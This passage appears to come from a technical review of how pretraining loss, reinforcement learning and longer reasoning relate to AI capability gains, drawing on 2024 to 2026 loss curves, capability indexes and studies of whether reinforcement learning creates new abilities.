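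Pachocki proposes that developers use loss, among other measures, to agree on common limits to AI development. Kaplan warns that a limit on loss alone could push developers towards reinforcement learning.

Kaplan's main objection to relying on loss is that large-scale reinforcement learning greatly increased capability while loss barely changed. Pretraining loss excludes reinforcement learning by definition, so the only new information in the data is the size of the gains that developers made without a much better base model.

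### Higher scores at nearly the same loss

To compare loss with capability, researchers need a single measure of capability. The research group Epoch AI combines scores on many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150. Anthropic has its own version, the AECI, and METR has the METR Capability Index (MCI).

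Anthropic's index gives these scores for four OpenAI models, as oaoage reports:

| Model | Loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

o1 and o3 are reasoning models, which OpenAI trained with reinforcement learning to write a long chain of thought before answering. o3 scored 22 points more than GPT-4o, although its loss was only 0.002 lower. That gain is larger than the one from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points less. Anyone who ranked these models by loss would have put GPT-4.5 first, and it came third.

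Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 fit the same pattern, with almost the same loss but scores of 130, 133 and 140.

Epoch AI's index allows a rough split of OpenAI's progress into gains that came with lower loss and gains that did not. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 113 in June 2023, GPT-4 had scored 126 on its release that March, and GPT-5.2 scored 153 in December 2025. The 13 points between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 came with a drop in loss of about 0.08. The 27 points between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 came with little change in loss, according to Don't Worry About the Vase.

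By this measure, about a third of OpenAI's gain up to the end of 2025 came with a lower loss. The share falls to less than a quarter if we start from a later version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which scored 118. Even that may be too high, because OpenAI could also have improved its post-training between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

Open models allow a more careful estimate because outsiders can measure their loss. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, examined 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters. He measured the loss of each base model in a way that doesn't depend on the tokenizer, and fitted each finished model's ECI as a linear function of that loss and the release date.

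At equal loss, the fitted score rose by 6.9 points a year (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open models as a group improved by 13.3 points a year, so about half of their progress (52%, interval 35% to 75%) would have happened without any reduction in loss.

The fit accounts for 90% of the variation in scores, but it is a correlation across a few models. The release date stands in for everything other than loss that changed over those 18 months, including post-training, longer chains of thought and better training text whose benefit didn't appear in the loss. Ivanov himself doubts that the figure would apply to closed models whose developers could improve only their post-training.

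None of these percentages measures a separate contribution, because a better base model can also make post-training more effective. Raschka describes pretraining as the stage that gives a model knowledge and post-training as the stage that lets it use that knowledge. Suppose, for illustration, that a model's score is its knowledge multiplied by its ability to use it. A model starts with 2 units of each and scores 4. Better pretraining raises knowledge to 3 and the score to 6, and better post-training then raises the ability to use it to 4 and the score to 12. Pretraining seems to have added 2 points and post-training 6. If the developer makes the same improvements in the opposite order, each adds 4.

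A model can also have a high loss and still be capable. Ivanov points out that a model giving the letter Z a probability of zero would have an infinite loss on any text containing a Z, yet it could be extremely capable.

### A faster fall in loss without a jump in scores

Loss began falling faster in 2026. Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's models by release date, with a break between them. They left out the unreleased internal model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend give a factor of between four and ten, according to Techkoll.

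At these rates, loss fell by about 0.07 in the three years before the break and by about 0.12 in the nine months after it. A model with a loss of 0.76 is 0.06 above the range in which Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities. Loss would take almost three years to fall that far at the earlier rate and less than five months at the later one.

If loss determined capability, the indexes should have started rising faster at about the same time. METR finds no such acceleration in either the ECI or its own index. According to Epoch AI, the highest ECI of any released model has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning.

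The best score was 156.2 in early February 2026. By Epoch AI's later count, it reached 166 with an OpenAI model released on 3 September, a rate of about 17 points a year. That is a little faster than before, but far from seven times as fast. The small increase in speed could also be noise, since many of the top scores are uncertain by about 3 points either way.

A rough calculation gives an idea of how large the mismatch is:

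1. GPT-4 scored 13 points more than GPT-3.5 Turbo with a loss 0.08 lower, or about 1.65 points for each 0.01 of loss.
2. At that rate, OpenAI's falling loss was worth about 4 points a year before the break and 26 points a year after it.
3. The best scores were rising by 14 points a year before the break, so about 10 points a year must have come from something else.
4. If those other gains had continued, scores would have risen by about 36 points a year in 2026, but they rose by about 17.

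The rate in the first step is crude because it attributes all the improvement between the two models to lower loss. But even if each 0.01 reduction in loss raised scores by half as much, they would have risen by about 25 points a year.

On 5 December 2026 three METR researchers, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich, suggested as an explanation that models differ both in how well they predict each token and in how well they use many tokens of output. For example, two models may predict text equally well, but one may use a long answer to catch its own mistakes while the other strays from the problem. The ECI and the MCI let models use output tokens flexibly, so they depend on both factors, whereas a base model's loss reflects only how well it predicts each token.

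One possible explanation is that OpenAI's models from 2024 and 2025 improved mainly in how they used their output, while those from 2026 improved more in prediction. This comes from an unfinished METR research note, which doesn't necessarily represent the organisation's view.

The explanation fits the earlier period well, because reasoning models such as o3 gained so much at the same loss. It fits 2026 less well, because the indexes kept rising in a nearly straight line, so gains from better use of output would have had to slow just as gains in prediction sped up. At the rate used in the calculation, lower loss alone would have added 26 points a year, which is more than the total rise, so the use of output would have had to get worse. More likely, a given drop in loss now adds fewer points to the index than it did between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

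The indexes may also be missing some of the improvement. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in the title of METR's own survey of recent models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The ten highest scores in Epoch AI's listing are for models released by early September, so these scores may not yet reflect the lowest losses on OpenAI's chart.

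If METR's idea is right and prediction improved sharply in 2026, scores should have risen faster on tests that require models to answer immediately, without a chain of thought. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. This is consistent with METR's idea, but it concerns one model from a different company.

### Whether the fall is an artefact

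Toby Ord, whose *The Scaling Paradox* stressed how much compute each reduction in loss takes, worries that the shape of OpenAI's graph comes from how the company took its measurements. Zvi Mowshowitz, on his blog *Don't Worry About the Vase*, doubts this but considers it possible.

The chart may not correct for a change in tokenizer. GPT-4o's tokenizer has a larger vocabulary than the one OpenAI used for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. If it splits the same code into 5% fewer tokens, a model that predicted the code exactly as well as GPT-4 would have a loss of about 0.96 instead of 0.91, because the same total loss would be averaged over fewer tokens. GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 would then be a real improvement of about 0.05, even though it looks close to GPT-4's loss.

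If the change of tokenizer wasn't corrected for, the flat part of the curve would look flatter than it was, and some of the 27 points that OpenAI seemed to gain at constant loss would have come with better prediction. But the switch happened in 2024, so it can't explain a fall that began in 2026 unless OpenAI changed the tokenizer again.

Ord is also concerned that the test consists of program code, and developers have been training recent models more heavily on code. Loss on code could therefore have fallen quickly while loss on other text fell slowly. That would explain why the indexes, which cover more than programming, did not speed up.

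Ivanov tested this concern on open models by measuring loss separately on web text, code and a mixture of other material, all newer than the models' training data, so the models couldn't have memorised it. The three sets of losses correlated strongly, and the choice between them made little difference to the 52% figure. This makes a large distortion less likely but doesn't rule one out at OpenAI, whose mix of training text could have changed more than the mix in open models. A second curve measured on prose would help settle this.

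The small sample affects the exact losses more than the trend. Every model predicted the same code, so an unusually easy or hard passage would move all the losses in the same direction. It would distort the trend only if it favoured the newer models.

### Two years of work arriving at once

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, argues that public information already explains most of the drop:

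1. OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years.
2. Greg Brockman, the company's president, described a model called Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition together.
3. By then OpenAI had much more computing power than its earlier base models had needed.
4. It could therefore fix its pretraining problems, apply two years of ordinary research and train several larger models in quick succession.

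The dates are compatible with this explanation. gw estimates five to six months between Spud and the base model of GPT-6.2 Astra, and outsiders usually estimate that a very large training run takes three to four months. gw considers this the leading explanation but doesn't claim it is certain.

The average over the whole period supports gw's view. Loss fell by 0.15 between GPT-4's release in March 2023 and late 2026, when it reached 0.76. That is about 0.04 a year, which is faster than the 0.022 a year of the slow period but only about a quarter of the rate after the break. A developer that made steady research progress but released most of the results in 2026 would produce a curve of this shape.

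GPT-4.5 is further evidence, because it shows that OpenAI could do better than the flat stretch suggests. OpenAI released it in February 2025 with a loss of 0.876, then went back to base models with higher losses. GPT-5.2, released ten months later, again had a loss close to GPT-4's. Release dates therefore make the break look sharper than it was, since OpenAI had trained a model with a lower loss a year before the fast decline began. GPT-4.5 was a larger model, though, and cost may have kept OpenAI from using a base of that size in its next products.

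Anthropic's steadier curve also fits the explanation that OpenAI was catching up after a delay, which should make OpenAI's break sharper. If the whole field had discovered something new in early 2026, both companies should have had a sharp break.

### AI systems that speed up AI research

Another explanation is that AI models have begun to speed up the research that produces their successors. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* estimates that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributes most of this speedup to AI helping with the research.

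In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that began in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist offers a different reading of the capability scores. OpenAI's scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's sped up similarly, but not until late 2025. Each company's scores sped up only once. If AI assistance had added a further speedup to the one from reinforcement learning, the trend for the best models overall should have sped up twice, to about four times its original rate. The later speedup may therefore be the result of Anthropic scaling up reinforcement learning about a year after OpenAI.

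Epoch AI's scores roughly match the timing. The score of Anthropic's best model rose by about 13 points a year between February 2024 and September 2025, and by about 22 points a year from then until June 2026. The trend in the best scores overall can hide a speedup like this. It hardly changed, because OpenAI held the lead while Anthropic was speeding up from a lower level.

The shape of Anthropic's trend depends on which models the chart includes. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart with several different selections, such as only public models or only the largest model family at each date. A single large jump with the Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one, also fits the data quite well. A jump would suggest a larger or better base model, while a lasting increase in slope is closer to what we would expect from AI helping with research.

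AI's work on research is unlikely to have caused the first breaks. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led less than 1% of the company's research and development work in February 2026 and 26% in August. Anthropic's scores had begun to rise faster before February, and OpenAI's loss began its steep fall that month.

The figures don't rule out a smaller role for AI. Engineers were using models to write code before the models led their own projects, and OpenAI may have used them differently. But Pachocki writes that an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining could come in 2027, which he would be unlikely to say if AI had already brought one about in 2026.

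### Better methods shift the curve

The scaling law assumes a fixed training method, and a better method shifts the whole curve of loss against scale. Even if researchers agreed that the 2026 fall in loss was real, they would still need to determine whether the scaling law explains it.

Microsoft's formula for MAI-Base-2 gives a loss of 0.89 at 10²⁴ FLOP and 0.82 at 10²⁵. A developer could get from 0.89 to 0.82 by using ten times the compute, or by staying at 10²⁴ FLOP and finding a method that needs only a tenth of the compute to reach any given loss. The formula predicts the gain from more compute, but it can't predict whether anyone will find the more efficient method.

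Such a formula can also be used to estimate how much extra compute OpenAI would have needed if it had kept its method fixed. Microsoft's formula has a floor of 0.696. If OpenAI's models followed the same curve, going from a loss of 0.90 to 0.76 would have taken about 700 times the compute. With the same exponent but a floor of 0.5, it would have taken about 11 times. A 700-fold increase would be very hard to reach in a year, but an 11-fold increase might not be. Nobody outside OpenAI knows the right floor for its code, so we can't tell from the published losses alone how much of the drop came from compute. That is why Raschka asks for the same chart with training FLOP on the horizontal axis.

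Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect and one of the leaders of the 2020 study of scaling laws, said that people tend to overestimate how much compute the company uses. According to 机器之心, he put most of the Claude models released in 2026 below 10²⁶ FLOP each, many of them far below, including some that were the most capable available. Improved methods must therefore account for a good deal of the improvement, but it is impossible to say how much without compute figures for earlier Claude models.

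*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, tries to explain an earlier estimate that better methods cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. The researchers removed important innovations from small models one at a time to see how much each contributed. Together, these innovations accounted for a factor of less than 10. Others that the researchers surveyed accounted for less than another factor of 10, which left most of the 22,000 unexplained.

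They found much of the remainder by training models of different sizes. The transformer's loss fell faster with compute than that of the LSTM, the main design for language models before it, so its advantage grew from small to very large as models got bigger. Most of the other innovations they tested helped by about the same factor at every size. When they extended these results to larger models, they could account for a factor of 6,930, most of it from replacing LSTMs with transformers.

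To see how the advantage grows, suppose that the loss above the floor is proportional to compute to the power −0.15 under an old method and −0.18 under a new one, and that both methods reach the same loss at 10¹⁸ FLOP.

| Compute with the new method | Compute the old method needs | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ FLOP | 10¹⁸ FLOP | none |
| 10²⁰ FLOP | 2.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP | 2.5 times |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 16 times |

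The saving rises from 2.5 to 16 times because an existing method is used with more compute. An analyst who compared the best models of each year would mistakenly count the whole increase as progress in methods.

For this reason, there may be no single answer to how much of the fall in loss came from better methods and how much from scale. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that methods for small models have improved much more slowly than people assumed, and that any estimate of progress depends on the model size and the older method used for comparison. If OpenAI spent two years developing methods with steeper curves, it would have gained most from them when it trained larger models.

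### Claims that scaling is ending

Raschka already insisted in 2025 that pretraining had not reached a plateau and was merely "boring", while most of the attention went to reinforcement learning. OpenAI's figures help explain why others thought it had. From GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, the company's models improved for almost three years with little change in pretraining loss. The loss then fell below 0.8, so the earlier plateau was not a limit.

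Sara Hooker argues instead, in *On the Slow Death of Scaling* (2025), that the relationship between training compute and performance is uncertain and changing quickly, and that recent small models often outperform much larger ones from a few years earlier. On Epoch AI's index, for example, Google's Gemma 4 (31 billion parameters, April 2026) scores 142, while Meta's Llama 3.1 (405 billion parameters, July 2024) scores 129.

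Such comparisons show that size alone is a poor guide to capability when methods differ, which agrees with the work on algorithmic progress and with OpenAI's results up to 2025. They don't show that size has stopped helping when the method stays the same. The three sizes of Llama 3.1 are a better test of that:

| Parameters | ECI | Gain over the next smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 115.4 | |
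| 70 billion | 125.5 | 10.1 |
| 405 billion | 129.0 | 3.5 |

The larger models are still better. The second step multiplies the parameters by 5.8, compared with 8.8 for the first, but this explains only part of its smaller gain. Diminishing returns like these are compatible with a scaling law, but three scores with ranges of several points can't determine the shape of the curve.

Hooker's argument is therefore strongest as a claim about where developers get the most for their money. Between 2023 and 2025, OpenAI gained far more on the indexes from post-training and reasoning than from lower loss. The 2026 figures show that OpenAI could still lower the loss. But they don't show that it could have done so by adding compute without changing its method, because OpenAI hasn't said how much compute each model used.

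## Reinforcement learning and longer thinking: new abilities or better use of old ones

OpenAI's o3 scored far above GPT-4o with almost the same pretraining loss, so most of its gain came from reinforcement learning and from thinking for longer before answering. The Kaplan and Chinchilla formulas don't include either factor. Each has its own scaling curves, which researchers have tested much less than those formulas. Researchers also disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or only helps it make better use of what it learned in pretraining.

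### How checked answers change a model

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, describe a typical procedure for problems whose answers a program can check:

1. The model writes 16 answers to the same problem, each with its own chain of thought. The answers differ because the choice of tokens is partly random.
2. A checker gives each answer a reward, for example 1 if the result is right and 0 if it is wrong.
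3. The training program subtracts the average reward of the 16 answers from each answer's reward. The difference is the answer's "advantage".
4. The program adjusts the parameters to make the tokens of answers with a positive advantage more probable, and those of answers with a negative advantage less probable.
5. It repeats this with other problems, thousands of times.

If 4 of the 16 answers are right, the average is 0.25, so each right answer has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one has −0.25. If only one is right, its advantage is 0.94 and each of the others has −0.06, so training reinforces a rare success more strongly. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

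The checker scores only the result, so training reinforces a pointless step in a successful answer as much as a useful one. The signal therefore provides little information. Ord estimates in *How Well Does RL Scale?* that reinforcement learning provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information per FLOP as next-token prediction.

Reinforcement learning can raise a model's score without teaching it a new method. For example, a model might try method A on 90% of its attempts and method B on 10%. If method A works 10% of the time and method B works 80% of the time, the model succeeds on 17% of attempts. Training it to always choose B would raise its success rate to 80% without making it better at either method.

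### Computation at the time of answering

A model with 8 billion parameters uses about 1.6 × 10¹¹ operations to answer in ten tokens, at two operations per parameter for each token. If it first writes 12,000 tokens of reasoning, it uses about 1,200 times as many. It can also read what it has written, so it can build on intermediate results, check them, or give up on one approach and try another.

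Reinforcement learning helps a model use this extra computation. According to Ord, it notably improved the first reasoning models even when their chains of thought stayed the same length, but most of the gain came from making much longer chains useful, about 30 times as long in his example. Pachocki similarly says, in an interview published as The Transcript Desk's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code*, that OpenAI uses reinforcement learning to help models learn from their context more efficiently.

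### An S-shaped curve for reinforcement learning

Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to study how scores rise with reinforcement learning, where a GPU-hour is one hour's work by one AI chip. They fitted this formula:

*R*(*C*) = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀)/(1 + (*M*/*C*)^*B*)

*R* is the share of answers that are right after the model has trained with compute *C*. *R*₀ is the share at the start, *A* is the ceiling, *M* is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and *B* sets how steep the curve is. With *B* = 1.70, the value for their longest run, the formula gives:

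| Compute as a multiple of *M* | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2% |
| 0.5 | 24% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 76% |
| 10 | 98% |

The longest run trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems. An S-shaped curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours predicted a performance ceiling of 64.5%, and the model followed that curve closely up to 100,000 GPU-hours. An ordinary power law fitted to the same data predicted a ceiling of 100%. When the researchers left out more of the early training, the power law's ceiling dropped to 74%, while the S-shaped curve's ceiling stayed the same.

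Unlike the pretraining law, this curve measures the share of right answers on 1,000 problems held out from the training collection, so it can't rise above 100% and doesn't predict scores on other kinds of task. Its points come from successive stages of a single run, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues compared hundreds of separately trained models. It was also extrapolated much less far. Khatri and colleagues extended their curve to twice the compute they had fitted it on, and to almost three times for a larger model. OpenAI forecast GPT-4's loss using some models trained with a ten-thousandth of its compute.

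The ceiling depends on the training setup and the model's size, so it isn't a limit of the task or of reinforcement learning in general. In one experiment, calculating the model's last layer with more precise numbers raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. Allowing longer answers also raised it, although the model improved more slowly at first. A larger model had a much higher ceiling and passed the smaller model's score with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute.

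Later work suggests that such curves are less general than the pretraining law. *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) finds that scaling depends on both total compute and how the base model interacts with the chosen problems. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared S-shaped curves with straight lines on a logarithmic scale of compute. Their accuracy in predicting later training varied with the training problems and the subject of the test.

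Pretraining loss still matters for what reinforcement learning can achieve. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, trained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on records of human chess games, then trained some of them further with reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. At equal reinforcement learning compute, the models with lower pretraining loss solved more puzzles, with a rank correlation of 0.93 to 0.99. Models pretrained on more games also improved faster. The same pattern appeared in a language model with 1 billion parameters trained on mathematical text.

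In these experiments, loss and reinforcement learning compute together almost completely determined the score, although loss alone did not. This supports the idea that a better base model makes post-training more effective. But Shen and colleagues used the same training recipe throughout, while commercial developers change theirs.

### The returns to training and to thinking

Ord compares the two kinds of scaling using charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. They show scores on AIME, a difficult American mathematics contest for school students:

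| What OpenAI increased | Gain from 100 times as much | Increase needed to go from 20% to 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking time | 20% to 80% | 100 times |
| Reinforcement learning compute | 33% to 66% | 10,000 times |

A later chart for o3 supports the second row. The score rose from about 26% to 88% as reinforcement learning compute increased 10,000-fold. Scores for several other models and benchmarks rise similarly with thinking time, although some level off below 80%.

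Ord then compares reinforcement learning with pretraining. By the estimates he cites, 1,000 times the thinking time improves a model about as much as 100 times the pretraining compute, roughly the increase from each GPT generation to the next up to GPT-4. Reinforcement learning needs twice as many tenfold increases as thinking time does for the same gain, so it would need six, or a million times the compute.

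This estimate is rough. OpenAI removed the numbers from the horizontal axes of the o1 charts, so Ord had to infer their range from the spacing of the marks. Most of the data come from one company and a few benchmarks. As Ord notes, the straight lines are only the middle of an S-shaped curve, so the rate can't hold near the top. The estimate also assumes that methods stay the same, although Khatri and colleagues found large differences between training recipes.

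His point about compute depends less on the exact rate. Early reinforcement learning used so little compute that a tenfold increase hardly affected the training total. Once it uses as much as pretraining, another tenfold increase raises the total from 2 units to 11, a factor of 5.5. Longer thinking instead increases the compute used for each answer.

Ord wrote in October 2025 that developers had nearly exhausted the gains that reinforcement learning could deliver with little compute, and that they might have lost the ability to turn compute into more intelligence. He assumed that pretraining had stalled, but the rapid fall in the loss of OpenAI's models in 2026 contradicts this.

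### Ten tries or two hundred

Elicitation means getting a model to show an ability it already has, while creation means giving it a new one. Researchers usually try to tell them apart with pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* sampled answers is correct. If the base model can solve a problem given enough attempts, they count the ability as already present.

If a model solves a problem on a fraction *p* of its attempts, its pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts is correct, is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With *p* = 2%, the chance that 256 attempts all fail is 0.98²⁵⁶, or 0.6%, so a model that rarely solves the problem in one attempt has a pass@256 of 99.4%.

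This also explains how training can raise a model's usual score while reducing the number of problems it can solve. In an invented example, the base model has a 2% chance of solving each problem in a test, while the trained model has a 70% chance on 60% of the problems and no chance on the rest.

| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 42% |
| 16 | 28% | 60% |
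| 64 | 73% | 60% |
| 256 | 99% | 60% |

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found curves that cross in this way for mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about 9 points at 128 attempts. During one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

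Lucky guesses could have produced this result, since a model can reach the right number by bad reasoning. To check, Yue and colleagues read the base model's answers to the hardest problems it had solved in a set of school mathematics problems. For 24 of the 25 problems, at least one answer had sound reasoning throughout. Guessing is also unlikely to produce programs that pass a full set of tests.

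The researchers concluded that the trained models' reasoning already existed in the base models. As further evidence, they showed that a base model assigned high probability to its trained version's answers, but they checked this on only two problems. They also found that distillation, in which a model trains on a stronger model's answers, did extend what a model could solve. That makes sense because the stronger model's answers can contain steps that the weaker one would hardly ever write.

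### Problems gained and problems lost

A model's pass@256 can fall even when it learns to solve new problems, if it loses the ability to solve more problems than it gains. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked problems that a base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable during training, while the model lost the ability to solve other problems that it once could.

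Chance could account for part of that gain. If a model has a 0.1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, there is a 77% chance that 256 attempts all fail. A second set of 256 would then have a 23% chance of including at least one success, even without training. But the study also reports that pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks when the researchers restricted the updates to one group of training problems. That comparison covers whole benchmarks, so this kind of luck can't explain it.

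Cheng and colleagues most often found the same pattern as Yue and colleagues, in which training raised pass@1 but lowered pass@1024. On BoxNet, however, a task the base model rarely solved, training a Qwen model on mathematics raised both measures, pass@1 from 3.8% to 9.9% and pass@1024 from 34% to 51%.

Longer training may also matter. Yue and colleagues had left open whether more training would change their result. ProRL (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for 16,000 GPU-hours on a mixture of reasoning tasks, and according to Khatri and colleagues, this uncovered solution strategies beyond the base model's abilities.

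### Composing known skills

A model that has learned two skills may be unable to combine them. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, using made-up functions that change a string of letters. For example, one function might reverse a string and another might double each letter. They first taught a model what each function does, then trained it with reinforcement learning on problems that apply one function to the result of another.

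The trained model could handle new pairs of functions and chains of more than two. The skill also carried over to a different task, as long as the model already knew that task's basic operations. Next-token training on the same data didn't have these effects. Reinforcement learning on only Yuan and colleagues' single functions didn't either, since it made the model better at those functions but not at combining them.

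Other experiments found limits to this result. In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning extended a model's ability from two-part chains of algebra problems to chains of three to five parts, but only if the model had seen some two-part examples beforehand. Without them it didn't improve at all, although it had the separate skills. *OMEGA* (2025) found strong gains on single mathematical skills, weak gains on combinations of skills, and accuracy near zero on most problems that required a new kind of strategy.

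Results on more ordinary mathematics are better. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of existing problems so that the second needed the answer to the first. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on these pairs solved 69% of chains of three problems, compared with 40% when trained on the original problems. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) studied puzzles that require combining given numbers to reach a target. Trained models solved larger puzzles than they had practised on and used unfamiliar arrangements of steps, though some arrangements remained difficult.

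Whether composition counts as a new ability depends on how finely we divide abilities. A model that can do *f* and *g* but not *f* followed by *g* lacks something that later training supplies, though it learned *f* and *g* themselves in earlier training.

### The edge of competence

Commercial models train on so much text that outsiders can't tell which skills a base model has already practised. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) avoided this problem in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* by generating all the training data themselves. They pretrained a model with 100 million parameters on word problems that took 2 to 10 arithmetic operations, then gave it reinforcement learning on problems of different lengths. They counted an answer as correct only if every step was right.

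| Operations in the problem | Base model with 128 attempts | Effect of reinforcement learning on pass@128 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 10 | Almost always succeeds | None |
| 11 to 14 | Sometimes succeeds | Rises after training on problems of this length |
| 15 to 20 | Almost never succeeds | Rises after training on problems with 11 to 14 operations |

The largest gain was 42 points. Zhang and colleagues call the middle range the model's "edge of competence". It matters because the model needs at least one right answer to learn from a problem. With 16 attempts, a model with a 1% chance of success gets one about 15% of the time, while a model with a 0.01% chance gets one only 0.16% of the time. Practice on the middle range improves the steps that longer problems also need.

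These results reconcile much of the earlier evidence. Yue and colleagues tested mathematics and programming, which base models have seen often, while Yuan and colleagues used invented functions. Zhang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning could transfer a skill to a new setting, such as from zoos to schools, if simple examples of that setting made up at least 1% of the pretraining data. At 0.1%, the transfer failed. They also tested adding "mid-training", a stage in which the model continues next-token prediction on text similar to the reinforcement learning problems. For the same compute, this combination beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8% on the hardest problems.

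The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) cites a formal argument that this kind of training can't make progress if the base model never produces a correct answer. That is true when the model never solves any problem in the training set. If it solves some of them, it may still learn to solve one it has always failed, because it uses the same parameters for every problem and training on the easier ones can improve those parameters.

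### Strategies that appear during training

A method that the base model didn't use would be more direct evidence that reinforcement learning creates new abilities. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) built an artificial task in which they could check every step. The model learned rules for shortening strings, such as replacing "ae" with "c" and "bc" with "a". During reinforcement learning, it had to reduce a long string to a single letter in at most 256 tokens, and the reward depended only on the format and the final letter.

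At the two hardest levels, the base model solved none of the 32 problems with 1,024 attempts each. The trained model could solve such problems within 16 attempts. It had begun to combine rules, for example by replacing "bae" directly with "a" instead of going through "bc". These shortcuts became common about 5,000 rounds into training and later became more common than the original rules. The model reused most of them on other problems, so they weren't just lucky guesses. Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model, developed similar shortcuts when it learned to simplify logic circuits.

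This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can build a procedure the model almost entirely lacked before. But the 256-token limit makes the contrast look larger. The harder problems were hard because their step-by-step solutions didn't fit within that limit, so the base model might have solved some of them with a higher one.

In ordinary language models, researchers have mostly found that trained models use a mixture of old and new methods. Cheng and colleagues compared how a Qwen model solved 240 questions before and after training, with 16 answers per question each time. The average number of distinct methods per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, but 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a method that appeared in none of the base model's 16 answers to the same question. On one programming question, the base model compared every pair of positions in all 16 answers, while the trained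 model used a faster search in 11 of its answers.

Shen and colleagues found a similar mix in chess. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mainly made the model more likely to choose correct moves it already preferred. On hard puzzles, it sometimes raised a correct move from below 5% probability into the top three, but it also made wrong moves more likely.

Neither result proves that anything was new. A method that the base model uses in 5% of its answers has a 44% chance of not appearing in a sample of 16, so "absent from 16 answers" and "below 5%" are weak evidence that the base model lacked the method. Cheng and colleagues themselves show that training can widen or narrow the range of problems a model solves in a fixed number of attempts just by changing how often it uses existing strategies.

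Examining the models' internal features gives a similar result. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning strengthened features the base model already had. It also reports 13 features whose link to reasoning was near zero at the start of this training and clear by the end. The paper calls these features new, but they could be existing ones that the model began to use for reasoning, since they may have served another purpose before.

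### When an ability takes a million attempts

As with other long tasks, small improvements in each step of a chain of reasoning can look like a new ability. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) uses this to explain how reinforcement learning makes unsolved problems solvable. If a problem takes 20 steps and the model gets each right 60% of the time, it solves the problem about once in 27,000 attempts. At 95% per step, it succeeds 36% of the time. In a test of 256 attempts, the model would almost certainly fail every time before training and succeed at least once afterwards, even though it had learned no new kind of step.

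Allowing more attempts doesn't solve the problem, because a language model gives every possible token some probability. Even a model that picked tokens at random from a vocabulary of 50,257 would write a particular 100-token proof about once in 10⁴⁷⁰ attempts. Yue and colleagues acknowledge this and rely on 128 or 1,024 attempts because those numbers are practical to run. With no limit on *k*, the number of attempts, every model would count as having every ability, and reinforcement learning could never count as creating a new one.

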